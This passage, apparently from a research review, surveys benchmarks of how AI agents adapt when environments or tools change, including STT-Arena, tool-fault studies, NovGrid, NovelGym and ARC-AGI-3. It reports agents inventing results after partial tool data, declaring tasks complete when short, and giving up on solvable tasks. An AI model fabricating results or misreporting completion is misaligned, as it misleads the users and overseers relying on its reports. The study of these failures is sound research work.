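| Multiplicative weights | Weighted vote, based on every past round | Whether the model combines long-run evidence well |
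| Follow the leader | Copies the expert with the fewest mistakes so far | Whether it can at least identify the best expert |
| Previous winners | Majority vote of the experts who were right last time | Whether it remembers more than one round |
| Majority vote | Every expert counts equally, always | Whether it learns anything about the experts |
| Random guessing | Ignores the experts | Whether it uses the advice at all |

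When one expert was clearly best, DeepSeek-V3, given only the record of past rounds, did about as well as majority vote and the previous-winners strategy. In other runs, the researchers had the model write itself a short note after every round. The table shows its average regret relative to the best single expert after 100 rounds, under two descriptions of the same task.

| Experts | Weather forecasts, no note | Weather forecasts, note | Abstract predictions, no note | Abstract predictions, note |
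|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly best | 12.7 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| All similar | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| One almost always wrong | 21.9 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |

The full record was in the context with or without the note, so the note added no new evidence and only put the existing evidence in a usable form. In the weather version, most notes became running scores within a few rounds, such as 94 correct out of 100 for one forecaster and 45 for another. The extra regret without a note is therefore mostly updating error. The prompt told the model that some experts might be consistently more accurate than others, and to use past outcomes to find them. This makes it less likely that the model used a short memory because it expected the experts' reliability to change, which would be a prior error about the task.

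A smaller model, Qwen-3-14B, did worse with notes in five of six comparisons and about the same in the sixth. In these runs the note replaced the record of earlier rounds, and the model wrote down only what had just happened, so it lost what the previous note had recorded. When one weather forecaster was clearly best, Qwen's regret rose from 13.1 without notes to 32.0 with them. DeepSeek-V3 still did better with notes than without, even when they replaced the record. An evaluator who adds a memory to an agent's harness should read what the agent writes there.

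Both models had to answer without reasoning first, so current reasoning models might do better. The experiment also never changed an expert's accuracy, and a running score that works well in stable conditions can slow adaptation after a change. Suppose one forecaster is right 90% of the time and another 50%, and after 50 days they swap. The first then leads by about 45 points to 25, and the second catches up by only 0.4 points a day. An agent that follows the higher score will trust the wrong forecaster for roughly another 50 days and make about 20 unnecessary mistakes. If it scored only the last ten days, it would switch after about five. A model could therefore have low regret on Anand and colleagues' test and still adapt slowly, while a model that did badly there because of its short memory might recover fastest.

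### Plans that break in the middle

An agent that uses tools rarely receives a score after each step, so when its plan stops working, it must find out why. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 227 tasks in which this happens, all in simulated environments. Each task contains a trigger, which is code that changes the environment or the available tools as soon as certain conditions hold. In one example, the agent has to ship insulin to a clinic. After it dispatches a vehicle, an emergency closure moves the delivery deadline from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m. The agent can discover this by looking up the clinic's opening hours, and it then needs to recall the shipment and send a faster vehicle by a direct route.

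Before accepting a task, the researchers had one AI agent write a plan that ignored the trigger and another carry it out, to confirm that the plan failed. This should prevent an agent from passing by luck without adapting. In most tasks, code checks whether the final state of the environment meets the goal. Thirty tasks become impossible after the trigger, and an agent passes these if it recognises that the task is impossible and tells the user.

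| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hypothetical agent that always reports failure | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 13.2% |

Claude-4.6-Opus scored highest of the models tested, all of which date from May 2026 or earlier. The last row is a calculated score for an agent that gives up at the first obstacle. That agent would beat GPT-5.4-mini overall, even though giving up on a solvable task is overreaction. Results on the impossible tasks therefore need careful interpretation, because only the solvable tasks can reveal that an agent gives up too easily.

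Some changes were much harder for the models than others. They did comparatively well when a time window expired, when a vehicle turned out to be at another depot, or when demand shifted resources elsewhere. They did badly when priorities changed order, when new rules closed a route, or when one failure caused others further along. Hui and colleagues also ran four of the models on versions of the tasks without triggers. All four scored higher and their ranking changed substantially, so a test in stable conditions would have been a poor guide to which model copes best with change.

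Repeated attempts helped, but the best of three models still solved fewer than 50% of the tasks, even when one success in eight attempts counted as solving a task. If some attempts from the same starting point succeed, the agent must be able to find the right explanation. The tasks it fails in all eight attempts are the natural place to look for hypotheses the agent lacks, though it may also fail them because the repair is too long or intricate.

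By comparing successful runs with failed ones, Hui and colleagues identified three common failures.

**Acting on a stale state.** An agent had to make sure that irrigation of a field began at seven o'clock. It assumed that an irrigation schedule existed, asked for it under a guessed name and got the reply that no such schedule was found. It then tried more than 20 other names. The assumption was a prior error and the repetition was an updating error, but the mistake was less in the agent's belief than one might think. Suppose it was 90% sure at first that a schedule existed, and each guess had a 5% chance of hitting the right name if so. After 20 failed guesses, the correct belief is still 76%. What the failures should have changed was the agent's method, since the next guess had less than a 4% chance of working. It could have checked whether the field had any schedule at all, or created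 one. (The published account includes no moment at which a schedule disappeared, so the belief may have been wrong from the start and never "stale".)

**Misdiagnosing the change.** Another agent was booking a flight from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule required a transit visa for passengers like this one. The booking tool returned a message that the passenger was ineligible for this routing. The agent took this for a formatting problem and resubmitted the booking with the passenger number in different formats. It then suspected a temporary fault, checked the flight's status, found seats available and tried again. Finally it chose a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

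Seats would have been available whether or not this passenger was allowed on the flight, so the status check should have left the agent's belief unchanged. Treating it as confirmation of a temporary fault was an updating error. The earlier steps are harder to classify. The agent made an updating error if it considered a legal restriction and dismissed it, because the word "ineligible" was strong evidence for one, but if it never considered the possibility, the fault was a hypothesis missing from its prior. To find out which happened, an evaluator could restart the run just after the rejection and ask a copy of the agent to list possible causes with their probabilities. If the list includes a legal restriction with a reasonable probability, the hypothesis was available to the agent.

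A third agent didn't check whether its revised plan had met the goal. It had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine to a clinic. When a refrigeration failure put the first warehouse's stock in quarantine, the agent correctly turned to a second warehouse and sent the 320 doses there. It received confirmation of the dispatch and declared the task complete, although the delivery was 180 doses short. A third warehouse had another 200 doses, but the agent never looked there.

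This agent had detected the change and understood it. Both numbers, 500 and 320, were in its context, so the loss counts as an updating error in a tally, but that label would mislead a developer trying to fix the problem. The agent needed to compare the result with the original request, and better inference from evidence about warehouses would not have helped. If the second warehouse had sent 320 doses but reported 500, the agent could not have found the shortfall by comparing anything in its context. The failure would then have been a prior error about how reliable such reports are.

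Training can reduce all three failures. Hui and colleagues collected 2,212 successful runs and had a language model edit them so that the agent diagnosed the failure before retrying, looked at the environment again after a change and checked the final result. Training a small model, Qwen-3-4B, on the edited runs raised its score from 10.6% to 25.1%. Further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, brought it to 27.2%. Training on the unedited runs gave 23.1%, and that model made about twice as many tool calls per task. Much of the gain came from the impossible tasks, where the score rose from 10% to 64%. On hard tasks it rose only from 3% to 14%.

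### When a tool returns bad data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. In each run, the researchers made one chosen tool call go wrong in one of nine ways. Some faults were temporary, with a 50% chance that a retry would work. Others were permanent, but every task had another route to the answer. The fault occurred the first time the agent made the chosen call, so the agent had no earlier successes with that call to discount. It had only a general expectation about tools, formed in training.

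Across 2,100 runs with faults, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. The other runs were either honest failures, in which the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no answer, or fabrications, in which it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 63% of runs, nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it fabricated in 19% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4. The kind of fault affected the outcome more than the choice of model did.

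| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool returns garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Call times out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, the agent read half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the right figure was $48,750.

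Agents here rarely repeated a dead call as the courier agent did. Agents repeated the same visibly failing call three or more times in only 8% of runs with permanent faults, and 82% of those repeat-call runs ended in an honest report. Agents that retried at most once fabricated about three times as often as agents that kept repeating the call. This doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest, because a call that returns half the rows does not visibly fail and gives the agent no reason to retry. But an evaluator who counted repeated calls to detect updating error would have missed most of the fabrication.

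To check that the content of the tool's reply was responsible for the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues varied only the reply and kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when they got partial data, 20% when they got a valid but empty result, and 16% when the tool refused the request. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal, while for Llama-3.1-8B it hardly changed.

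When an agent gives a wrong total because it received only half a table, the type of error depends on whether the reply showed signs of being incomplete. If nothing indicated that rows were missing, the agent had no evidence to update on. It made a prior error by trusting tools too much, and the remedy is to check, for example by counting the rows. If the reply looked incomplete, ignoring that was an updating error. The same experiment suggests that both occurred. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning before they acted, fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%. The replies were no different, so reasoning must have helped the agents use clues they otherwise missed. Adding an instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication after refusals and network errors, but after partial data the rate was 40%, slightly higher than without it. An agent can't follow such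 an instruction if it doesn't know that data is missing.

Permission errors have a different explanation. Agents seldom solved these tasks, but most reported the problem honestly, so their beliefs about the file were right. The harness had blocked them from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 10% to 82%. Most of its earlier failures therefore came from the restriction rather than from a prior error or a failure to learn from the denial, although each task contained an alternative route that a better agent would have found. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 4% even without the restriction.

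### When the environment announces the change

Changes should be easiest to cope with when they come with instructions. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with tools for looking up places, telephone numbers and ticket prices. In a value redirection, the tool returns a message that a value is out of date, along with the new one, such as ID 2048 in place of ID 1024. In a tool redirection, the tool returns a message that it is obsolete, along with the name of a replacement. A courier tool that returned "this field is now called postal_code" would be giving the same kind of instruction. An agent that keeps using the old call after such a message is making an updating error, unless it has grounds to distrust the message.

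One measure of adaptability is e^−(n−1), where n is the number of times the agent makes the same invalid call. The first call is in effect treated as prior error and does not lower the score, since the agent could not have known it was invalid. Each repeat does lower it, to 0.14 after three calls and about 0.0001 after ten.

Lv and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One learned by imitating demonstrations in which every tool call worked. The other learned by reinforcement, so it met failures in practice. Both became nearly perfect on unchanged tools. When the tools redirected them, the reinforcement-trained copy usually followed the new instructions. The copy that had learned from demonstrations often read the redirection as a success, invented the result it had expected and carried on with its plan. Tool redirection reduced its accuracy by 45 to 48 percentage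 points, depending on the length of training, compared with 8.5 points for the original model. (The original model had less accuracy to lose, so the drops don't show that training made the model worse in absolute terms.)

Lv and colleagues favour the explanation that clean demonstrations never reward a model for reading a tool's reply, because the next step is always the planned one. To test a remedy, they added redirections, errors and renamed tools to 30% of the training examples, along with the correct response to each. At the end of training, tool redirection lowered performance by 5 points. An updating error within a run can therefore come from the developer's choice of training data, and it can be treated in the same way as a prior error, by changing that data.

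Reinforcement training did not stop the model from making up answers when a necessary tool failed permanently and had no alternative. The copy trained on demonstrations answered as if nothing had happened. The reinforcement-trained copy generally acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but still made up an answer. This is another example of the knowing-doing gap, because the model did not act on its correct belief. The researchers suspect that the reward caused this, since every training problem had a solution and the model was never rewarded for declining to answer.

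When a tool returned an empty value without explanation, both copies coped badly, and they got worse with further training. An empty reply might mean the tool has failed or there is nothing to find, so it is weaker evidence of a change than an instruction is. The more a model had trained with working tools, the less it explored when one failed.

### Lessons in context or in weights

So far the agents had to adapt within one task. An agent that works in the same place for weeks can also carry lessons from task to task, either by keeping records of past attempts in its context or by updating its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two methods by giving Qwen3.5-9B a stream of tasks in each of four environments: faults in one software project, jobs in a file system, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and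 faulty queries to one database. There were 109 tasks, and the researchers ran each stream in five different orders.

Each task is scored before the agent may learn from it. The agent makes 16 separate attempts with the same context and weights, and its score is their average success. Only afterwards can the attempts enter its context or change its weights. The agent then practises the task again, but these later attempts do not count. This rule stops an agent from raising its score by remembering the answer to a task it has just seen, so any improvement has to come from other tasks in the same environment. The score therefore mainly reflects how good a prior the agent has built up, although each attempt takes several steps, so the agent can also update during an attempt.

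| How the agent adapts between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| Best policy for keeping past attempts in context | 49.4% |
| The same policy, plus weight updates by reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

The reinforcement method, GRPO, compares the attempts at a task and makes the more successful ones more likely. On average, it helped regardless of how the agent managed its context. Another way of updating weights, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the feedback, had mixed results. Most of the benefit came from context, which also takes less compute because it requires no training.

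Run records show that agents with past attempts in their context made fewer lookups and finished sooner, but they also often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying the result. Adding reinforcement learning restored some of these checks without bringing back the unnecessary lookups, perhaps because attempts that omitted a necessary check tended to fail and earned no reward.

The project, the database and the laboratory worked the same way throughout these streams, which is when relying on memory is safest. If someone reorganised the database partway through, an agent that had stopped inspecting it would have a confident but wrong prior and would avoid the queries that could correct it. How it manages its context would then matter more. Two of the policies that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested drop the oldest attempts when space runs out, so records of the old database would eventually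 disappear. The other two stop adding attempts once the space is full. An agent with frozen weights and one of those policies would still be reading about the old database months later, with no room to add newer attempts.

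## How do benchmarks separate the initial drop from the recovery?

After an agent's environment changes permanently, its average score depends on both how far its performance falls and how quickly it recovers. To measure these separately, researchers let an agent reach steady performance, change its environment without warning, and record its score in every episode (one complete attempt at the task) before and after the change.

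DARPA, the US military's research agency, used this design in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the programme's test beds, the board game Monopoly. An agent plays 100 games against three standard opponents. During one game the evaluators change something, such as the rent on a hotel or the order of the properties on the board, and the change remains for the rest of the games. The teams that build the agents do not know which changes are possible.

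The evaluators recorded each agent's win rate before and after the change, and whether it detected the change. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no earlier false alarm, which penalised agents that mistook unlucky dice rolls for a change.

Detecting a change and coping with it turned out to be different skills. The agent that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built detected only 32% of the hard changes to the board's layout, yet it won 82% of the games that followed them, compared with 76% on the normal board. When the hard changes introduced new classes of property or action, it detected 48% of them, against 24% for the best competitor, but won only 29% of games, against 43%. An undetected change may do little harm, and an agent can detect a change without knowing how to respond.

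The win rate after the change still combines the drop with the recovery, so two agents can have the same win rate and still differ in the same way as the two courier agents that both scored 80%.

### Measuring each part of the curve

Two sets of small grid worlds come with measures for the separate parts. In one example from Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, an agent has to pass a locked door to reach a goal. At first a yellow key opens the door, and from a chosen episode onwards only a blue one does. The doors and keys look the same as before, so the agent finds out only when the yellow key fails. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, use a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials and makes a pogo stick. Writing S for the agent's success rate, they define

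novelty impact = S before the change − S immediately after it

time to adapt = time from the change until performance levels off again

final performance = S once performance has levelled off

Balloch and colleagues have similar measures for the last two, and add the agent's performance after a single episode of experience with the change. They also measure "resilience", which uses a frozen baseline, but the meaning of that word has shifted. In 2022 they defined it as

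resilience = frozen agent's performance after the change − a random agent's performance

In a later dissertation, Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, defines it as

resilience = best performance before the change − frozen agent's performance after it

High resilience is good under the 2022 definition and bad under the 2024 one, which is close to Goel and colleagues' novelty impact. The 2022 paper reports a resilience of 0.0531 for a standard reinforcement-learning agent after the switch of keys. A random agent never earned any reward in that world, so this value means the agent earned almost nothing while its learning was frozen. If it had been earning 0.9 before the switch, its resilience under the 2024 definition would be about 0.85, which a reader who knew only the 2022 paper would think was excellent. Once the agent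 could learn again, its reward reached 0.22 after one episode and levelled off at 0.8 after about 300,000 steps.

The size of the drop poorly predicts how fast an agent recovers. Goel and colleagues compared agents that learned the whole task by reinforcement with hybrid agents, which follow a plan based on a written description of the world and start learning only when an action in the plan fails. The table shows one agent of each type after two changes. In the first, fences surround the trees that the agent needs for materials. In the second, the crafting table is on fire and the agent has to fetch water.

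| Change | Agent | Novelty impact | Steps to adapt | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Hybrid | 0.41 | 66,400 | 0.95 |
| Fence | Reinforcement only | 1.00 | 701,760 | 0.92 |
| Fire | Hybrid | 1.00 | 252,000 | 0.95 |
| Fire | Reinforcement only | 1.00 | 127,200 | 0.96 |

The fire reduced both agents' success rate to zero, but the agent that used only reinforcement recovered in half as many steps. (Goel and colleagues write that hybrid agents adapted faster to every change. Their own figures for the fire contradict this.)

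Time to adapt can be misleading on its own, because an agent whose performance levels off quickly may have settled at a poor level. In Balloch's comparison of exploration methods, the average adaptation time covers only the runs that levelled off both before and after the change, so a method that usually fails to recover could still get a good average from its few successes.

Some changes cause no drop. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a chest appears that contains everything the agent needs. The hybrid agents ignored it because their old plan still worked and no action failed. Balloch describes a world where lava becomes safe to walk on, opening a shorter route to the goal. One of the three agents tested there never found that route. If an agent keeps avoiding the lava, its performance curve stays flat, and only a comparison with an agent that knows about the shortcut reveals the loss.

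Goel and colleagues therefore also measure whether the agent finishes faster after adapting than it did before the change. The agents that used only reinforcement finished about three steps sooner once the chest was there.

### Two agents and one change

Suppose agents A and B both score 90 before a change. Agent A falls to 20 and then climbs steadily, reaching 85 in the tenth episode and staying there. Agent B falls to 60 and stays there. For simplicity, suppose also that a frozen copy of each agent would keep its first post-change score, and that a random agent scores 10.

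| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty impact | 70 | 30 |
| Resilience, 2022 definition | 10 | 50 |
| Resilience, 2024 definition | 70 | 30 |
| Time to adapt | 10 episodes | None |
| Final performance | 85 | 60 |
| Total score after 10 episodes | 525 | 600 |
| Total score after 50 episodes | 3,925 | 3,000 |

B leads after ten episodes and A leads after 50. Their totals are equal after 13 episodes, and from then on A gains 25 points per episode. If the world changes again every ten episodes and each agent responds the same way each time, B is the better choice. If the world changes less often than every 13 episodes, A is better, unless poor performance at the start causes harm that good performance later cannot repair.

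Part of the loss during the recovery is due to the prior, as with the courier agent's five failed calls. To separate that part from the loss due to poor updating, an evaluator needs to know how quickly a good learner could have recovered from the same starting point.

Suppose that 85 is the best possible score in the new world and that a good learner would climb steadily from either agent's first score to 85 by the fourth episode. An agent that knew about the change in advance would score 4,250 over 50 episodes. A falls short of this by 325 points, of which the good learner would also have lost 130. A's prior error is therefore 130 and its updating error is 195. B falls short by 1,250 points, of which 50 are prior error and 1,200 are updating error. B had the better prior, and its smaller drop makes it look robust, but it learned nothing from 50 episodes of evidence. (A missing hypothesis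 could produce the same flat line, in which case the fault would lie in B's prior after all.)

The choice of 85 also matters because some changes make a task harder for every agent, such as when a door that needed one key now needs two. An agent that falls from 90 to 85 and stays there may already be doing as well as any agent could. Training a new agent from scratch in the changed world gives a rough idea of what score is achievable.

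The initial drop is harder to measure in language models because they can learn in context even when their weights are frozen. By the end of its first episode, an agent may already have recovered from most of its initial mistakes. To measure the drop, an evaluator has to clear the agent's memory before each episode and look at its first few actions separately.

### Games without instructions

In a grid world like NovGrid, researchers know roughly what an agent expects because they trained it in the original world. Commercial language models have learned from vast amounts of text, so evaluators can't easily tell what the models expect of a new task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games, is designed to make most of the models' prior knowledge irrelevant.

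*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) uses games that require only what psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that objects persist and collide, simple geometry, simple physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The instructions tell a model to win but do not explain the rules or what counts as winning.

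The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The score for a level is

level score = (human baseline's number of actions ÷ agent's number of actions)²

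with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15. An agent that completes only the first three can't score more than 40%, however few actions it takes.

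The foundation also estimates how few actions a player would need if they already knew the rules. Subtracting this estimate from an agent's count gives the agent's regret against an informed player. Suppose an informed player needs 20 actions for a level, the human baseline is 50 and an agent takes 80. The agent takes 60 more actions than the informed player, the human takes 30 more, and the agent scores 39%. The score does not show how many of the agent's 60 extra actions came from a wrong expectation and how many came from slow learning.

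It also doesn't capture slow recoveries. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This hardly affects the scores, because a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. But an agent that was about to work out the rules gets the same zero as one that never would have, and that difference matters when studying recovery.

About ten members of the public tried each game without practice, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for a level was originally the second-best player's action count. In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation changed it to the median count among players who completed the level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and an unlucky choice put the lowest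 count out of reach. The foundation also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115% at the same time, so that one mediocre level would not outweigh excellent play in the rest of a game. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

This is still a demanding standard, because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level. In one public game, only two of 12 players reached the end.

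### Reading the reasons for a low score

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the frontier models tested, at 0.5%. A score that low shows that something went badly wrong, but not what. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs together with the models' written reasoning. AI coding tools compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

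The models often mistook a new game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as though it were *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. That is a prior error, and it occurred even though the designers had tried to avoid resemblance to existing games.

Claude Opus 4.7 clearly showed entrenchment in another game. It completed the first level in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this theory to work, so completing it gave little evidence against the theory. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. The theory kept failing there, but Opus kept using it and never recovered.

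GPT-5.5 had almost the opposite problem. In a game about reflections, it correctly described the mirror effect but then compared the game to *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong* without settling on a plan. The foundation concluded that Opus committed to wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any. Both models scored below 0.5%, so the scores alone would not have revealed this difference. But the software around the model may have contributed to GPT-5.5's trouble.

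### What the harness discarded

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described two features of the official harness that made learning harder. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages.

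OpenAI ran its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with both features changed. Its harness kept the model's reasoning and summarized older material when the conversation grew too long (compaction). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. Losing its reasoning after every move may well be why GPT-5.5 wandered from one theory to another, but OpenAI's comparison used the later model, so it does not establish this.

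The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between actions and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
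|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that AI might still need far more exploration than people even when it could solve the games.

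The model's weights and the games were the same in both columns, so Astra began each game with the same expectations. The columns differed in how much of its earlier thinking Astra could use later. At maximum effort, Astra fell 37.3 points short of a perfect score with the Standard harness, and the adapter eliminated 35.9 of those points. If "the agent" means the model and harness together, almost all of the shortfall was updating error caused by the harness. A developer who had seen only the Standard results might have spent months retraining the model instead of improving its memory.

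With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning, an odd result that supports this explanation. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model that reasons a little in private loses that work after each move. The foundation does not report testing this.

The news site The Next Web titled its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's test, and it scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. Astra also coped much better than its predecessor without those features, scoring 62.7% on the private games with the official harness, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Standard harness allows a model to keep notes, and Astra wrote dense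 ones, recording objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented for each game. If a model could write such notes but doesn't, its forgetting is partly due to the model itself.

ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, under the same conditions for every developer's model. The adapter tests what the model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, took a similar view after OpenAI's July report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts different settings for different providers if they report the settings and the cost clearly.

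Better memory does not fix every failure. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write code to search its own history of actions. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another, so lost information can't have been the only obstacle in the second game.

A harness can also contain knowledge of the games, in which case a higher score is weak evidence of learning. ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could into one harness on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and that harness scores 95.3% on the public games. It reduces prior error by giving the model information about what to expect, whereas retained reasoning reduces updating error. An evaluator can tell which error a harness reduces by testing it on games its designers have never seen.

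### Can a game stay new?

A public game is no longer new once people publish solutions to it. By April 2026, players and developers had submitted nearly a million results on ARC-AGI-3's public games, and these may be in the training data of any model trained since then. To show the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games without learning anything, because it replays human moves and so starts with a perfect prior for those games.

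For this reason, the official scores exclude the public games. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games have to go through the developers' own systems. It keeps another 55 for a competition and shares them with very few partners. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the two sets have few rules in common. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, but this gap does not by itself show that the model had already seen the public games.

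Keeping a game secret ensures a model has not memorised it, but the model may still have been trained on many similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation's evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

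The record score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and to 99.9% in September. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, but Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%. The list does not give the harness for each score. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 is in line with the adapter results, while its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 comes from the official harness, so the difference between the two scores exaggerates how much the model itself improved.

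The best models now learn these games with fewer actions than people do. Part of that improvement may come from better expectations about how such games work, and part from better use of evidence during play. An agent with good expectations but poor updating will struggle when a game breaks the usual pattern. Astra can check itself to at least some extent. In a harness that let it write code, it built a model of a maze game with moving guards and a separate program that compared the model's predictions with what happened on screen.

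An evaluator could combine the two kinds of benchmark. An agent would play several levels of an unfamiliar game until it played efficiently, and then the evaluator would silently swap the functions of two keys. A second copy of the agent would play the same game with the keys swapped from the start. The number of extra actions the first copy needed after the swap, compared with the second copy on the same levels, would measure how much its outdated belief slowed it down. If most of the extra actions came in the first few moves after the swap, the agent would have recovered quickly. If they continued for several levels, the evaluator could repeat the test with the agent's reasoning retained, to see whether the model or its harness was slowing the recovery.

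## When does adapting make an agent worse?

An agent can do worse by adapting than by carrying on unchanged. Suppose the courier company's network fails for ten minutes, and the courier agent concludes that the booking tool no longer works. It orders taxis for the parcels and saves a note to do the same in future. The tool recovers by half past eight, but the agent keeps paying for taxis. The agent did adapt, but its losses after half past eight are updating error because it learned the wrong thing from the failure.

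To show that adapting helped, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without it. A frozen baseline supplies this. On the same sequence of events,

value of adapting = frozen copy's loss − adapting copy's loss

In the taxi case, the value is negative because a frozen copy would have retried for ten minutes and then booked as usual. Image recognition researchers have made this comparison most often, using models that adapt without being told whether their answers were right.

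### Adapting without correct answers

An image classifier gives a probability to each possible label, such as "cat" or "dog". In test-time adaptation, a trained classifier receives unlabelled images in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts some of the classifier's weights, and the adjusted classifier then classifies the next batch.

With no labels, the algorithm needs something else to improve. *Tent* (2020) introduced the best-known choice, which is to make the model more confident. It minimises entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

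entropy = −(sum over all labels of p log p)

With two labels, entropy is 1 bit when the model gives them equal probability and zero when it gives one label all the probability. Tent adjusts only the model's normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the signals passing through the network.

One step is easy to work out for a model with a single adjustable number, which it adds to the log odds of "dog" for every image. The log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of "dog", so they are positive when p is above 0.5. For an image with log odds z, the fastest way to reduce the prediction's entropy is to change the number in proportion to z × p(1 − p). Suppose fog makes every animal look a little more like a dog, and the model receives a batch of four images. The algorithm changes the number by 0.25, which is twice the average of z × p(1 − p) over the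 batch and a large step chosen for illustration.

| Image | Log odds of "dog" | Probability of "dog" | Push | Probability after the step |
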